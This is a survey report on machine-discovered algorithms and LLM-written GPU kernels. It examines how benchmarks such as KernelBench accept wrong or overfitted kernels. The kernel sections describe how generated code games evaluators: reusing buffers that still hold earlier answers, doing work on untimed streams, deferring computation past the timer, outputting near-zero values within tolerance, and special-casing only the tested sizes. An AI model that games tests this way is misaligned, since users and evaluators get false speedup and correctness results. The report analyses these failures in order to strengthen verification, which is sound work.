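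Methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic accumulate rounding errors differently when they use floating-point numbers. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) used the same symmetry to look for a version with smaller errors. Under one common way of measuring, the error bound for n×n matrices grows as n^2.335 for the new version and as n^2.628 for the 2025 version. The new version needs slightly more operations. If one measures the input matrices by their largest entry instead, Strassen's method still has the best bound.

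AlphaTensor also searched for methods that run fast on particular hardware, by adding the measured running time to the reward. Fawzi and colleagues tuned one method for an NVIDIA V100 GPU and another for a Google TPU, both on 8,192×8,192 matrices. The gains carried over to larger matrices, but a method tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

### One instruction fewer in a sorting routine

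*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, which builds assembly programs one instruction at a time. Its routines for sorting three, four and five numbers went into LLVM's C++ standard library, where larger sorts call them repeatedly.

The routines are based on *sorting networks*, fixed sequences of comparisons that each swap two values if they are in the wrong order. A network for three values A, B and C first puts B and C in order, then A and C, then A and B. The last two comparisons together produce these outputs:

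$$\min(A,B,C), \qquad \max(\min(A,C),\,B), \qquad \max(A,C)$$

AlphaDev's version computes min(A, B) as the first output and leaves the other outputs unchanged, which reduces the whole routine from 18 instructions to 17. This works because the first comparison guarantees that B ≤ C, so C can't be smaller than both A and B. The table shows what the two segments do with three sets of numbers, only the first of which satisfies B ≤ C.

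| A, B, C on entry | Original segment | AlphaDev's segment |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 7 | 2, 5, 7 | 2, 5, 7 |
| 5, 7, 2 | 2, 7, 5 | 5, 7, 5 |
| 1, 7, 2 | 1, 7, 2 | 1, 7, 2 |

Neither segment sorts the second or third set, because both rely on the first comparison. The original segment still keeps all three values, but AlphaDev's loses the 2 in the second set and writes 5 twice. In the third set, B is also larger than C, but the two segments' outputs agree. The outputs differ only when C is smaller than both A and B, so the weakest precondition for replacing one segment with the other is min(A, B) ≤ C, which is slightly less strict than B ≤ C.

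Callers of the complete routine don't need to know any of this. As with Souper's path conditions, the surrounding code guarantees what the shortened segment needs, as long as the segment stays where it is.

Sorting is also unusually easy to test completely. A routine that only compares and moves numbers handles 2, 5, 7 exactly as it handles 20, 50, 70, so trying every possible ordering covers all inputs. AlphaDev's tests for the three-element sort tried every ordering. This reasoning doesn't hold for the floating-point value NaN, which is neither smaller nor larger than any number, but C++ doesn't define the result of sorting a list that contains NaN anyway.

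Mankowitz and colleagues used AlphaDev to find a decoder for VarInt, a format that stores small integers in fewer bytes. They rewarded correct output on 80 inputs that cover common uses, and the resulting decoder ran about three times as fast as the human version on single values. Testing 80 inputs can't show whether it decodes every integer correctly, because its arithmetic can still handle two integers of the same length differently.

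The speedup from the sorting routines also depends on the input's length and order. In the C++ library, the gain was up to 70% for sequences of five elements but about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports tests with the routines inside Quick Sort. On random arrays, the best configuration was about 1.25 times as fast as the original at 10,000 elements, and the gain shrank as the arrays grew. On already sorted arrays, routines for six to eight elements kept a speedup of about 1.5 up to a million elements.

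People improved on AlphaDev's three-element sort almost at once. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) gives a plain C++ function that ran faster in the examples shown. With test overhead subtracted, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer with the compiler clang 15 and 24% longer with gcc 12.2, though these are single runs and the exact figures may not mean much. Newer versions of both compilers turn the C++ function into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so the shortest routine isn't necessarily the fastest.

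### Programs evolved to use less energy

*Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy* (Schulte, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) applies evolutionary search to the assembly code of whole programs, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long. The search starts with 512 copies of a program. It copies, deletes or swaps lines at random, often combines two variants, and runs each result on a small training workload. It heavily penalizes variants whose output differs from the original's and scores the rest on estimated energy use. After about 262,000 evaluations, it takes the best variant and undoes every edit that has no measurable effect on the score.

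On eight programs from the PARSEC benchmark suite and two machines, the average saving was 20% compared with the best compiler settings. The average drops to about 10% without blackscholes, a financial model that runs so quickly that the benchmark's designers wrapped it in a loop to repeat the same calculation. The search found ways to avoid the repetition on both machines.

Schulte and colleagues then ran 100 new tests per program, with randomly chosen command-line options (or, for blackscholes, random input files), and compared the output with the original program's.

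| Program | Energy saved in training, AMD | Energy saved in training, Intel | New tests passed, AMD | New tests passed, Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blackscholes | 92.1% | 85.5% | 100% | 100% |
| bodytrack | 0% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| ferret | 1.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| fluidanimate | 10.2% | 0% | 6% | 31% |
| freqmine | 3.2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| swaptions | 42.5% | 34.4% | 100% | 100% |
| vips | 21.7% | 20.3% | 100% | 100% |
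| x264 | 8.3% | 0% | 27% | 100% |

The failures have different causes. The AMD version of the video encoder x264 handled every new video correctly but apparently didn't work at all with some options. The Intel version of the image processor vips passed all 100 tests with random options but gave wrong output on PARSEC's other workloads, most of which are larger than the training workload. Neither kind of test alone would have found both faults. Fluidanimate, which simulates fluids, failed after many kinds of changes to its input, and its Intel version didn't even save energy.

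Ten of the 16 combinations of program and machine showed a saving during training, and three of those ten gave wrong results on held-out options or workloads. The sample is small, but the programs are large and realistic, and the comparison with the original program's output is strict. The cleanup step probably prevented further failures, because it restores code that the training workload never uses. Schulte and colleagues saw more failures without it, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

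Some savings also depend on the hardware. In swaptions, a program that prices portfolios, many small edits moved the code to addresses where the AMD processor predicted more accurately which way each branch would go. On another processor, the same edits might do nothing or slow the program down.

Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change a program's behaviour, and they recommend it mainly where someone controls how the program will be used, as in a data centre. They disclose this general risk but not the particular condition, such as which x264 options still work. Dorn, Lacomis and colleagues later made output accuracy an explicit part of the search in *Automatically Exploring Tradeoffs Between Software Output Fidelity and Energy Costs*, so that a user can decide how much accuracy to give up.

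### Packing rules written by language models

In *online bin packing*, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin immediately. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. Best-Fit, a simple and widely used rule, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, had a language model write scoring functions that choose a bin for each item, and kept the functions that needed the fewest bins on training data. One of its rules, FS1, came from 20 training sets of 120 items each, with item sizes from 20 to 100 and bins that held 150. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) found that FS1 puts an item in a bin if that would leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening an empty one if necessary,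 and it never leaves an amount in between.

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and two bins have 55 and 90 units free. Best-Fit puts it in the fuller bin, leaving 15 units that no later item can use because none is smaller than 20. FS1 puts it in the other bin, leaving 50 units, enough for many later items. The larger gap helps only if small items are rare and many more items are still to come. With 500 items, FS1 used 2% fewer bins than Best-Fit on average, but with fewer than 90 items it used more. FS1 was trained on sets of 120 items, which were just large enough to give it an advantage.

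Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five rules of this kind with five simple ones on 6,064 packing problems. FS1, FS2 and FSW came from FunSearch, and EoH and EoC from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics. Best-Fit came first overall, and it came first or tied for first on ten of the twelve data sets:

| Data set | Problems | Bin capacity | Fewest extra bins |
|---|---|---|---|
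| Augmented IRUP and Non-IRUP (two sets) | 500 | 2,500–80,000 | Best-Fit |
| Irnich | 240 | 500,000 or 1,500,000 | Best-Fit |
| Schoenfield Hard | 28 | 10,000 | Best-Fit |
| Scholl 1 | 720 | 100–150 | FS2 |
| Scholl 2 | 480 | 1,000 | Best-Fit |
| Scholl Hard | 10 | 100,000 | Best-Fit, First-Fit and EoC tied |
| Schwerin 1 | 100 | 1,000 | FS1 and three simple rules tied |
| Schwerin 2 | 100 | 1,000 | Best-Fit |
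| Waescher | 17 | 10,000 | Best-Fit |
| Randomly generated | 3,840 | 50–1,000 | Best-Fit |
| Angelopoulos | 29 | 100 | EoC |

The evolved rules won outright only on Scholl 1 and Angelopoulos, where the bins hold between 100 and 150 units. The rules were trained on bins that held 100 or 150. This suggests a hidden assumption about scale, and FS1's code supports that explanation because its thresholds are fixed numbers such as 7 and 21. Multiplying all item sizes and the bin capacity by 1,000 changes neither the best packing nor Best-Fit's packing, but gaps of 21 units or less then hardly ever occur. As a result, FS1 gives nearly every bin the same score and takes the first with enough room, as First-Fit does. That would also explain why FS1 came second overall, since First-Fit is a reasonable rule.

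FSW had no such fallback. On 5,000-item problems like those it was trained on, it used 0.69% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.14% for Best-Fit. Across the twelve data sets, FSW used 113% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.85% for Best-Fit, and it came last on every set.

Sim and colleagues tuned the numbers in the evolved rules, which changed the overall results by 2.5% at most. However, they used the original kind of data, so the tuning could hardly have corrected an assumption about scale. In another experiment, they used a genetic algorithm to generate difficult orders of items with sizes between 20 and 100. FS2 coped better than any other rule with the problems it had not been the best at, though it had ranked eighth on the twelve data sets. Its performance seems to depend much more on item sizes than on their order.

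Herrmann and Pallez replaced the evolved rules with a simpler one that has two adjustable numbers, a and b. It puts an item into the tightest bin if less than a units would remain, and otherwise uses only bins that would have more than b units left. With a = 5 and b = 24, it needed 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on FS1's own kind of data. Both numbers must be chosen to suit the data, but this takes only minutes on a laptop, and the assumption behind b is easy to see. If all items are smaller than b, the rule may fill each bin only to b units below its capacity c, and so use up to c/(c − b) times the minimum number of bins. For b = 21 and c = 100, that is up to 27% more than the minimum.

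### Side conditions and data distributions

AlphaDev's condition B ≤ C applies to one input, so a guard could check it with a single comparison. FS1's advantage depends on items that haven't arrived yet. A guard could stop using the rule once a small item appears, but it has no way to check how many items will follow. The advantage is also an average over many problems, so FS1 can do worse than Best-Fit on a particular problem even when the data come from the right distribution.

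Such a dependence may also be hard to describe. Herrmann and Pallez could read FS1's rule from its code, but not FSW's, because FSW's score for each bin depends partly on the neighbouring bin's score. They instead compared FSW's decisions with those of a simple rule, one item at a time, and found that FSW usually opens a new bin rather than leave less than about 20 units free. This threshold appears nowhere in its code. Even "items from a Weibull distribution" (a family of bell-like curves common in scheduling data) is too broad a condition for FSW, because its results on Weibull data with different parameters were so poor that they fell outside the chart.

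Even when a condition can be written down, someone has to think of it first. AlphaEvolve's search, for example, has no access to requirements that the user left out of the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

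Data-centre scheduling resembles bin packing, with jobs as items and machines as bins, and its workload keeps changing. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres using a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on more recent workloads not used in the search. After deployment, it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This is good evidence that the rule transfers to workloads slightly newer than those used to find it. If the mix of jobs later shifts, the rule will still place every job on a machine with enough room, so the only sign of trouble may be a gradual loss of capacity.

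## GPU kernels that are correct only for the tested sizes and values

A GPU kernel can silently return wrong numbers when it runs on sizes or values it wasn't tested on, whereas a packing rule applied to unfamiliar items wastes bins but still packs every item. Language models now write many GPU kernels, and the tests used to accept them usually cover only one size and a narrow range of values.

### How KernelBench accepts a kernel

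KernelBench has 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, short chains of operations, and larger blocks of a neural network. Each task includes a reference program in PyTorch and code that generates random inputs. A language model writes a kernel to replace the reference. The evaluator runs both on the same inputs, compares the outputs number by number, and measures the speedup.

The shape and the number format stay fixed. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* puts the number of random inputs at five, while Martínez and Sorensen describe a single draw for the softmax task. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, print the code for the comparison. It calls PyTorch's `allclose` function, which accepts a kernel if every number y_i in its output and the matching number r_i from the reference satisfy

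$$|r_i - y_i| \le \tau + \tau\,|y_i|$$

The evaluator sets τ to 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit numbers. For outputs far above 1, the rule allows an error of about 0.01% or 1%, respectively. For outputs far below 1, the allowed error stays at about τ, however small the correct answer is.

*KernelBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that many model-generated kernels crashed or gave wrong results. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* later presented a system of agents that passes all 250 tasks. According to Martínez and Sorensen, attention has since moved from whether models can write kernels to how fast those kernels are. A search that ranks kernels only by speed will keep any shortcut that passes the test.

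### Wrong answers within the tolerance

An output of all zeros passes the softmax task because the correct outputs are smaller than the test's tolerance. Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a row and divides each result by the row's total. With 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1 in a row, the total is about 676,000, so the correct outputs lie between 1.5×10⁻⁶ and 4.0×10⁻⁶, with an average of 2.5×10⁻⁶. The 32-bit tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is 25 times the largest of them, so any output whose values all lie between 0 and 10⁻⁴ passes.

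Martínez and Sorensen reviewed generated kernels and planted typical bugs in simple kernels that they had checked by hand. Three faulty softmax kernels passed the test. One lacked a barrier, the instruction that makes the threads of a block wait for each other, so threads could read shared data before others had written it. Another skipped half the output positions in its final loop. The third, written in the Python-based kernel language Triton, stored every value one place too far right. On a smaller matrix, the kernel that skipped positions was off by up to 7.7×10⁻⁴ and the shifted one by up to 6.5×10⁻⁴, both well above the tolerance. These results show how weak the test is, but not how often models make such mistakes, because some of the bugs were planted.

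NVIDIA's run-time tool Racecheck did flag the missing barrier. However, it checks only the memory shared by a block of threads, and it also reported races, which may be false alarms, in NVIDIA's own fast matrix multiplication.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the first 60 single-operation tasks and found four in which a kernel can pass by writing zeros:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass with 32-bit numbers | Zeros pass with 16-bit numbers |
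|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum along an axis | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Agarwal and colleagues' own 16-bit runs had already produced two wrong softmax kernels that no one had planted. One, scored at 1.741 times PyTorch's speed, applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row of its output added up to 384, the number of chunks, instead of 1. Typical values were about 0.001, which is 384 times too large but still within the 16-bit tolerance of 0.01. The 32-bit tolerance would have caught the error. They treated this kernel as their best result for two days. The other kernel had written just 0.3% of its output, and they investigated it only because its score of 283× was physically impossible.

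The chunked kernel would compute softmax correctly for rows of 1,024 numbers, so it does assume a row size. The test used rows of a different size, but its tolerance was too loose to catch the resulting error.

A task like this is easy to create by accident. The first draft of Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark included a task whose largest output was 0.0125, barely above the 16-bit tolerance. They now divide the total error by the size of the correct output and require a result below 0.02. An output of all zeros scores exactly 1 on that measure, so it fails at any scale. They also check properties that a particular operation must satisfy, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

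*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance separately for each input. It runs the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision and allows an error of four times the 99th-percentile difference between the two results, with a minimum of 10⁻⁸ plus one part in 100,000. If the softmax reference is accurate enough for that minimum to apply, a kernel may be off by about 0.4% of a typical output, and a kernel that outputs zeros fails.

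### Right answers outside the tolerance

The same comparison also rejects correct kernels. Martínez and Sorensen used the textbook matrix multiplication from their paper for KernelBench's matrix-vector task, treating the vector as a one-column matrix. The evaluator rejected it with a difference of 53.5.

The cause is rounding. Each output is the sum of 2²⁰ (about a million) products, which the textbook kernel adds from left to right and PyTorch adds in a different order. Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as of order one, but the figures fit much larger outputs. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as in the softmax task, a million products add up to about 262,000. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.03 apart, so nearly every addition near the end introduces a small rounding error. The tolerance at that size is about 26, and the accumulated error was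 apparently twice as large. When Martínez and Sorensen switched to Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error from each addition and corrects for it, the difference fell to about 0.03, roughly the gap between neighbouring numbers.

Five matrix multiplication kernels in Triton failed for a related reason. On recent NVIDIA chips, Triton's multiplication instruction by default shortens 32-bit inputs to a format called TF32, which keeps 10 of the 23 bits after the binary point. The kernels failed at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but passed at 10⁻³. When full precision was switched on, with no other changes, all five passed but ran considerably slower. The original kernels are usable wherever 10 bits are enough, but this condition isn't in the code because it comes from a default setting.

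Rejections like these pressure people who run benchmarks to loosen the tolerance, which lets more wrong kernels through. Stricter comparisons elsewhere don't prevent these rejections either. Li and colleagues compared six existing evaluators with their own audit, and each evaluator rejected between 5% and 12% of the 172 kernels that the audit had passed.

### Kernels that pass without computing the answer

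A kernel with a hidden assumption gives the right answer on the test input and fails only under other conditions, whereas a kernel that passes the test with a wrong answer has exploited a fault in the evaluator. Repeating the test on the same input with a strict comparison and clean memory can distinguish the two cases. If the kernel fails this second run, the fault is probably in the evaluator.

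Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by the benchmark's maintainers, lists the evaluator faults that models exploit most often, including one that gives a kernel credit for the reference's leftover answer when it has computed nothing. Some generated programs call PyTorch's own routines, or contain a new kernel but never run it. Others do the work on a different *stream* (a queue of GPU tasks) from the one being timed, so the timer stops before the work is finished. The maintainers warn that each time they fix such a fault, models find new ones.

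In the best-known case, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025, a system that was supposed to make GPU code up to 100 times as fast. Twitter users found that generated code was reusing memory buffers that still held earlier answers, which let it skip the computation. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha) mentions two more tricks in kernels from this system and from CUDA-L1, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Some kernels rely on the input never changing. Others return an object that does the calculation only when someone reads it, after the timing has ended.

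Sakana AI's researchers later built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) shows kernels that pass KernelBench's check with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The new benchmark also covers the backward pass, which calculates the gradients needed for training. The developers of CUDA-L1 tightened their test too. According to Martínez and Sorensen, it now compares outputs on 1,000 random inputs, forces delayed calculations to finish before the clock stops, waits for all streams, and rechecks suspicious speedups. The extra inputs make it much harder for a kernel to pass by luck, but if they all have the original shape, they don't test whether the kernel works on other shapes.

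One simple check is to compare a kernel's measured time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. NVIDIA's H100 can do at most 990 trillion a second in the 16-bit format bf16, so a measured time under 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. This check catches only extreme claims, so the chunked softmax, with its modest 1.741× speedup, would probably have passed.

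Sometimes the task itself is at fault. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43 KernelBench tasks from its own version, including some whose output was constant. For example, the average of a softmax over n numbers is always 1/n, so a kernel that returns 1/n without reading its input is correct for every row of ordinary numbers. Such a kernel doesn't fool the evaluator or assume anything about the values, but it is no evidence of the model's skill. The maintainers repaired many such tasks, including one that applied softmax to a single number and so always produced 1.

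They also enlarged most tasks, because dozens had finished within microseconds and their timings mostly reflected kernel startup. The ReLU task now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013. But longer rows make softmax outputs smaller, so enlarging a task to improve its timing can weaken the comparison of outputs.

### Right on the tested inputs and wrong elsewhere

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels from five systems on 176 tasks and six GPU models. One system's kernel for the average of e^x looks careful but is correct only when the values divide evenly into blocks. Each block loads a fixed number of values, and if the last block has too few, the kernel fills the empty places with zeros. This is the usual method for a sum, but the kernel does it before applying the exponential. Because e⁰ is 1, every empty place adds 1 to the total.

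The kernel is correct when the number of values is a multiple of the block size. Otherwise, its behavior depends on the number of values. The table uses KernelBench's tolerances and assumes blocks of 1,024 values and normally distributed inputs, for which the correct average is about 1.65.

| Values | Empty places | Error in the average | Passes at 32-bit tolerance | Passes at 16-bit tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
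| 100 | 924 | 9.24 | no | no |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.024 | no | yes |
| 1,000,000 | 448 | 0.00045 | no | yes |
| 1,048,576 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 10,000,000 | 384 | 0.00004 | yes | yes |

Large tests give the most reliable timings but are the least likely to expose this fault, because the few wrong terms have little effect among millions of correct ones.

The printed code has another problem, which Wang and colleagues don't discuss. Block 0 sets the total to zero, and then every block adds its share, but the code doesn't make the other blocks wait for block 0. If another block adds its share first, block 0 erases it. The kernel is therefore also correct only if block 0 zeroes the total before any other block adds to it. This may hold in most runs because GPUs tend to start blocks in order, and the problem can't occur with a single block.

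A careful softmax kernel subtracts the largest number in a row from every number in that row before applying the exponential, which prevents overflow without changing the result. Skipping this step can save a pass over the data, and tests with inputs between 0 and 1 don't reveal the omission. With 32-bit numbers, however, the exponential overflows once an input exceeds about 88. KernelBenchX includes a test that multiplies about one input in a thousand by 50, which would often push some values past that limit. KernelBench now has a function that draws inputs from several distributions, but its tasks don't use it by default.

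NaN and infinity are the extreme cases of untested values. A ReLU kernel that returns x if x is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise, turns NaN into 0 because NaN is not greater than anything, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. NaNs often mean that a training run has failed, so replacing them with 0 hides the failure.

Shah and Shrestha's audit suggests that this is common. It covered 2,638 Triton kernels from a public collection of training examples, all with a recorded speedup, which implies that an earlier evaluator had accepted them. Of these, 39.5% failed at least one check that needs no tolerance, such as running at all or giving identical results on five runs. Most of the kernels that failed did so on the check that scatters NaNs and infinities through the input. Without that check, the failure rate drops to 8.7%. A kernel meant to replace a PyTorch operation should handle NaN the same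 way, but a user whose data never contains NaN is affected only by the defects behind the 8.7% figure.

Another 40 kernels in the audit would not run at a different shape. This is the least harmful effect of a size assumption, because the failure is a crude guard against using the kernel at the wrong shape.

Li and colleagues report much higher rates. They audited kernels that evaluators had accepted, and between 52% and 67% of those the audit could decide on failed, depending on the evaluator. These rates are weak evidence about hidden assumptions, because the collection includes deliberately faulty kernels and the audit also fails kernels for calling forbidden library routines.

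*Number formats.* Some kernels keep a running total in the 16-bit format fp16 where the reference uses 32 bits. If such a kernel adds up a long list of 0.25s, the total grows correctly to 512 and then stops, because the next fp16 number is 512.5, and 512.25 rounds back down to 512. The kernel is correct for up to 2,048 terms, so it passes a test on short rows. Formats with 8 or fewer bits are harder still. In KernelBenchX, the five systems made 30 attempts at tasks that require *quantization*, the conversion of numbers to such formats. None succeeded, but the test caught these failures.

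A kernel may also be correct for only one memory layout. When PyTorch transposes a matrix, it leaves the numbers where they are and changes only the *strides*, the distances in memory between neighbouring rows and columns. A kernel that ignores the strides will read the original matrix instead of the transposed one, and if the matrix is square, it won't go out of bounds. Tests that always create a new matrix don't cover this case, so Li and colleagues include changed layouts in their audit.

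One of the verified kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' study multiplies two upper-triangular matrices, in which everything below the diagonal is zero. Like the faulty softmax kernel, it writes just over half of its output. Skipping the rest is a legitimate saving here because the product is also upper-triangular, so the unwritten entries should be zero. The result is correct only if the output buffer already contains zeros in those positions.

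A kernel can save time by writing every result into the same buffer. This works if the caller finishes with each result before the next call, as a test does when it checks one output at a time. But if a program still needs the first result after the second call, it will have been overwritten. Shah and Shrestha's audit found nine kernels whose only fault was reusing a buffer in this way. Running work on a second stream can also cause errors, because the caller may read the output before the kernel has finished writing it.

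Wafer, a startup that works on GPU kernels, runs each kernel several times on identical inputs and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This check catches kernels that request too much shared memory, which on AMD's platform can fail silently and leave different garbage each time. It may also reject correct kernels, because when many threads add to one total, the order of the additions can vary between runs and change the rounding.

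A kernel's speedup also depends on the GPU it runs on. Wang and colleagues ran the correct kernels on all six GPUs and compared each kernel's best and worst speedup over PyTorch. The best was typically about twice the worst, and in one case it was 21.4 times the worst. On NVIDIA's A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20.

### What happens in complete models

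The strongest evidence from real use comes from *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which put generated kernels into working models. The study first recorded the calls that 11 models made while processing real requests, including the shape, number format and strides of every input. It recorded 12.4 million calls, covering 87,700 distinct cases. For each operation, it tested kernels on up to five of these cases: the smallest, the median and the largest, and then the most frequent. The tests covered 582 cases, or 0.7% of the distinct ones.

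Five AI agents wrote kernels for these operations. Oliaro and colleagues took the kernels that passed and were at least as fast as the ones in production software, and put each agent's set unchanged into the 11 models. Each set had two versions, which made 110 deployments. Of these, 22 ran correctly, 72 crashed, and 15 ran but produced badly wrong output, such as images that contained only texture.

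They then removed faulty kernels until the model worked or they ran out of attempts. They identified the cause for 245 removals, counting a kernel once for each model it failed in:

| Cause | Removals |
|---|---|
| Crashed on inputs from the running model | 127 |
| Conflicted with PyTorch's compiler | 84 |
| Ran but gave wrong results | 27 |
| Hung or failed to load | 7 |

The crashes are the clearest sign of hidden assumptions about size, since they happened on shapes that the kernel test had never produced. Some compiler conflicts also came from a size assumption, because the kernels fixed a batch size that the compiler has to keep variable. Others happened because kernels called C++ code that the compiler can't analyse, which has nothing to do with the kernels' inputs.

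The 20% success rate applies to whole sets, which averaged about 14 kernels, and a set fails if any kernel in it is bad. If faults were independent, a failure rate of about 11% per kernel would produce that 20%. The agents also differed widely. KDA, which adds planning and review steps to a Claude model, accounted for 10 of the 22 successes. Claude Code, which uses the same model without those steps, had three, although its kernels had done at least as well as KDA's in the isolated tests.

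Much of the speedup disappeared as well. Four of the agents had average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times in the kernel tests, but complete models ran at only 0.96 to 1.25 times their original speed, even after the faulty kernels were removed. A kernel can only speed up its own share of the running time, so this doesn't have to mean that the kernels became slower. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that making a kernel 1.235 times as fast saves 0.6% of the total running time if its operation takes up 3% of that total. They also found that when transformers, the networks behind most language models, generate text, they spend over 80% of their time in routines that are already close to optimal.

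Combining generated kernels caused further failures. The agents had produced 71 successful kernels for whole network layers, tested on top of production versions of the smaller operations inside each layer. When Oliaro and colleagues replaced those operations with the agents' own kernels, which had also passed their tests, 26 of the 71 layers gave wrong results. The agents then rewrote the layer kernels with their own smaller kernels in place during testing. This produced 80 successful layers, compared with the 45 that still worked after the replacement.

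## GPU kernels that recognize the benchmark configuration

Oliaro and colleagues counted failures with many causes, including conflicts with a compiler, so their figures don't show how often a search that keeps only the fastest kernel ends up with one fitted to its test settings. Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker*, from August 2026, comes closest to measuring that.

### The experiment

The search uses the one-kernel loop and the scoring formula from the start of the report. It tests kernels on three configurations and holds out a fourth until the end. In every round, the language model receives the task description, the current kernel (the incumbent) and the results of its previous attempt.

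For each tested configuration, the feedback gives the model a label, the running time, the throughput as a share of what the hardware can sustain, and whether the kernel was correct. If three correct attempts in a row come within 15% of the current best kernel without beating it, the prompt also includes an instruction to try a structurally different approach.

Gallego used two suites of tasks, both in Metal, Apple's GPU programming language. Metal-Sci has ten tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating gravity among many bodies, and most of them allow small numerical errors. Metal-ZK has twelve tasks from cryptography, mainly from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The Metal-ZK tasks use whole numbers and require every output to match exactly. Depending on the task, the held-out configuration changes the problem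 size, the cryptographic parameters or the distribution of the data. Kernels receive all parameters at run time, and the task descriptions require code that works for any value.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each went through both suites once on an Apple M1 Pro, completing 65 searches in total. Most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds. Gallego counts a final kernel as an improvement if it scores at least 1.05 times as high as the starting kernel. The improvement transfers if the kernel is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the held-out configuration. Of the 53 improvements, 16 (30%) did not transfer.

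### The sixteen failures

| Task | Model | Speedup, tested | Speedup, held-out | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck round | Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 | tuned only for the tested configuration |
| Sumcheck round | Gemini | 7.27 | 0.93 | same |
| Carry-less multiplication | Opus | 2.10 | 0.34 | same |
| Hash tree | GPT-5.5 | 1.41 | 0.95 | same |
| Hash function | GPT-5.5 | 1.25 | 0.92 | same |
| Polynomial folding | GPT-5.5 | 1.34 | 0.94 | same |
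| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | same |
| Magnet simulation | GPT-5.5 | 1.09 | 0.88 | same |
| Fluid simulation | GPT-5.5 | 1.33 | 1.01 | same |
| Table lookup proof | Gemini | 36.5 | wrong | error in code the search never ran |
| Random sampling | Opus | 10.6 | wrong | same |
| Bucket scatter | Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 | fitted to data statistics or small sizes |
| Magnet simulation | Opus | 1.13 | 0.94 | same |
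| Fluid simulation | Opus | 1.46 | 0.97 | same |
| Number-theoretic transform | Gemini | 1.40 | 1.01 | no room to improve |
| Wave simulation | Opus | 1.26 | 1.00 | same |

All nine kernels tuned only for the tested configuration gave correct results on the held-out one, so they would have passed a correctness test. But eight of them ran slower on the held-out configuration than the search's starting kernel.

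The Fourier transform has the largest loss. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), an earlier paper on the first suite, includes the kernel's code. GPT-5.5 wrote special routines for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, the tested sizes. For any other side N, the kernel uses the textbook formula, which takes N multiplications per output value, while the starting kernel needs only log₂N steps. At the held-out side of 256, that is 256 multiplications compared with 8 steps.

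The two kernels with wrong results would do more damage in use. The sampling task draws random points in d dimensions. Opus wrote separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimension version for every other case. With 24 dimensions, that version processes 32 entries where the data have only 24, and the covariance of the samples ended up about ten standard deviations from its target. In the lookup task, Gemini wrote arithmetic for two prime moduli, but the search only ran one of them. For the other, the code replaces division with multiplication by a precomputed constant of about 9.2 billion, and Gemini's was off by 5. GPT-5.5 wrote the right constant in the same task, and its kernel ran 27.2 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration.

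The last two rows of the table don't indicate a problem. At those held-out sizes, the starting kernel already used nearly all the available memory bandwidth, so no kernel could have been much faster.

### A branch, a register limit and a data distribution

A sumcheck round is one step in proving the value of a large sum whose terms are each a product of d factors. The kernel must evaluate these products at d + 1 points. In the fourth round of the search, Opus added a fast path for d = 2, the only value in the tests. This path starts with the condition `if (d == 2u)` and needs three multiplications per pair of table entries and no loop. Other values of d go through a general loop, which the tests gave no reason to speed up. The task description forbids fixing parameters at compile time, and the kernel complies because it reads d at run time and then compares it with 2.

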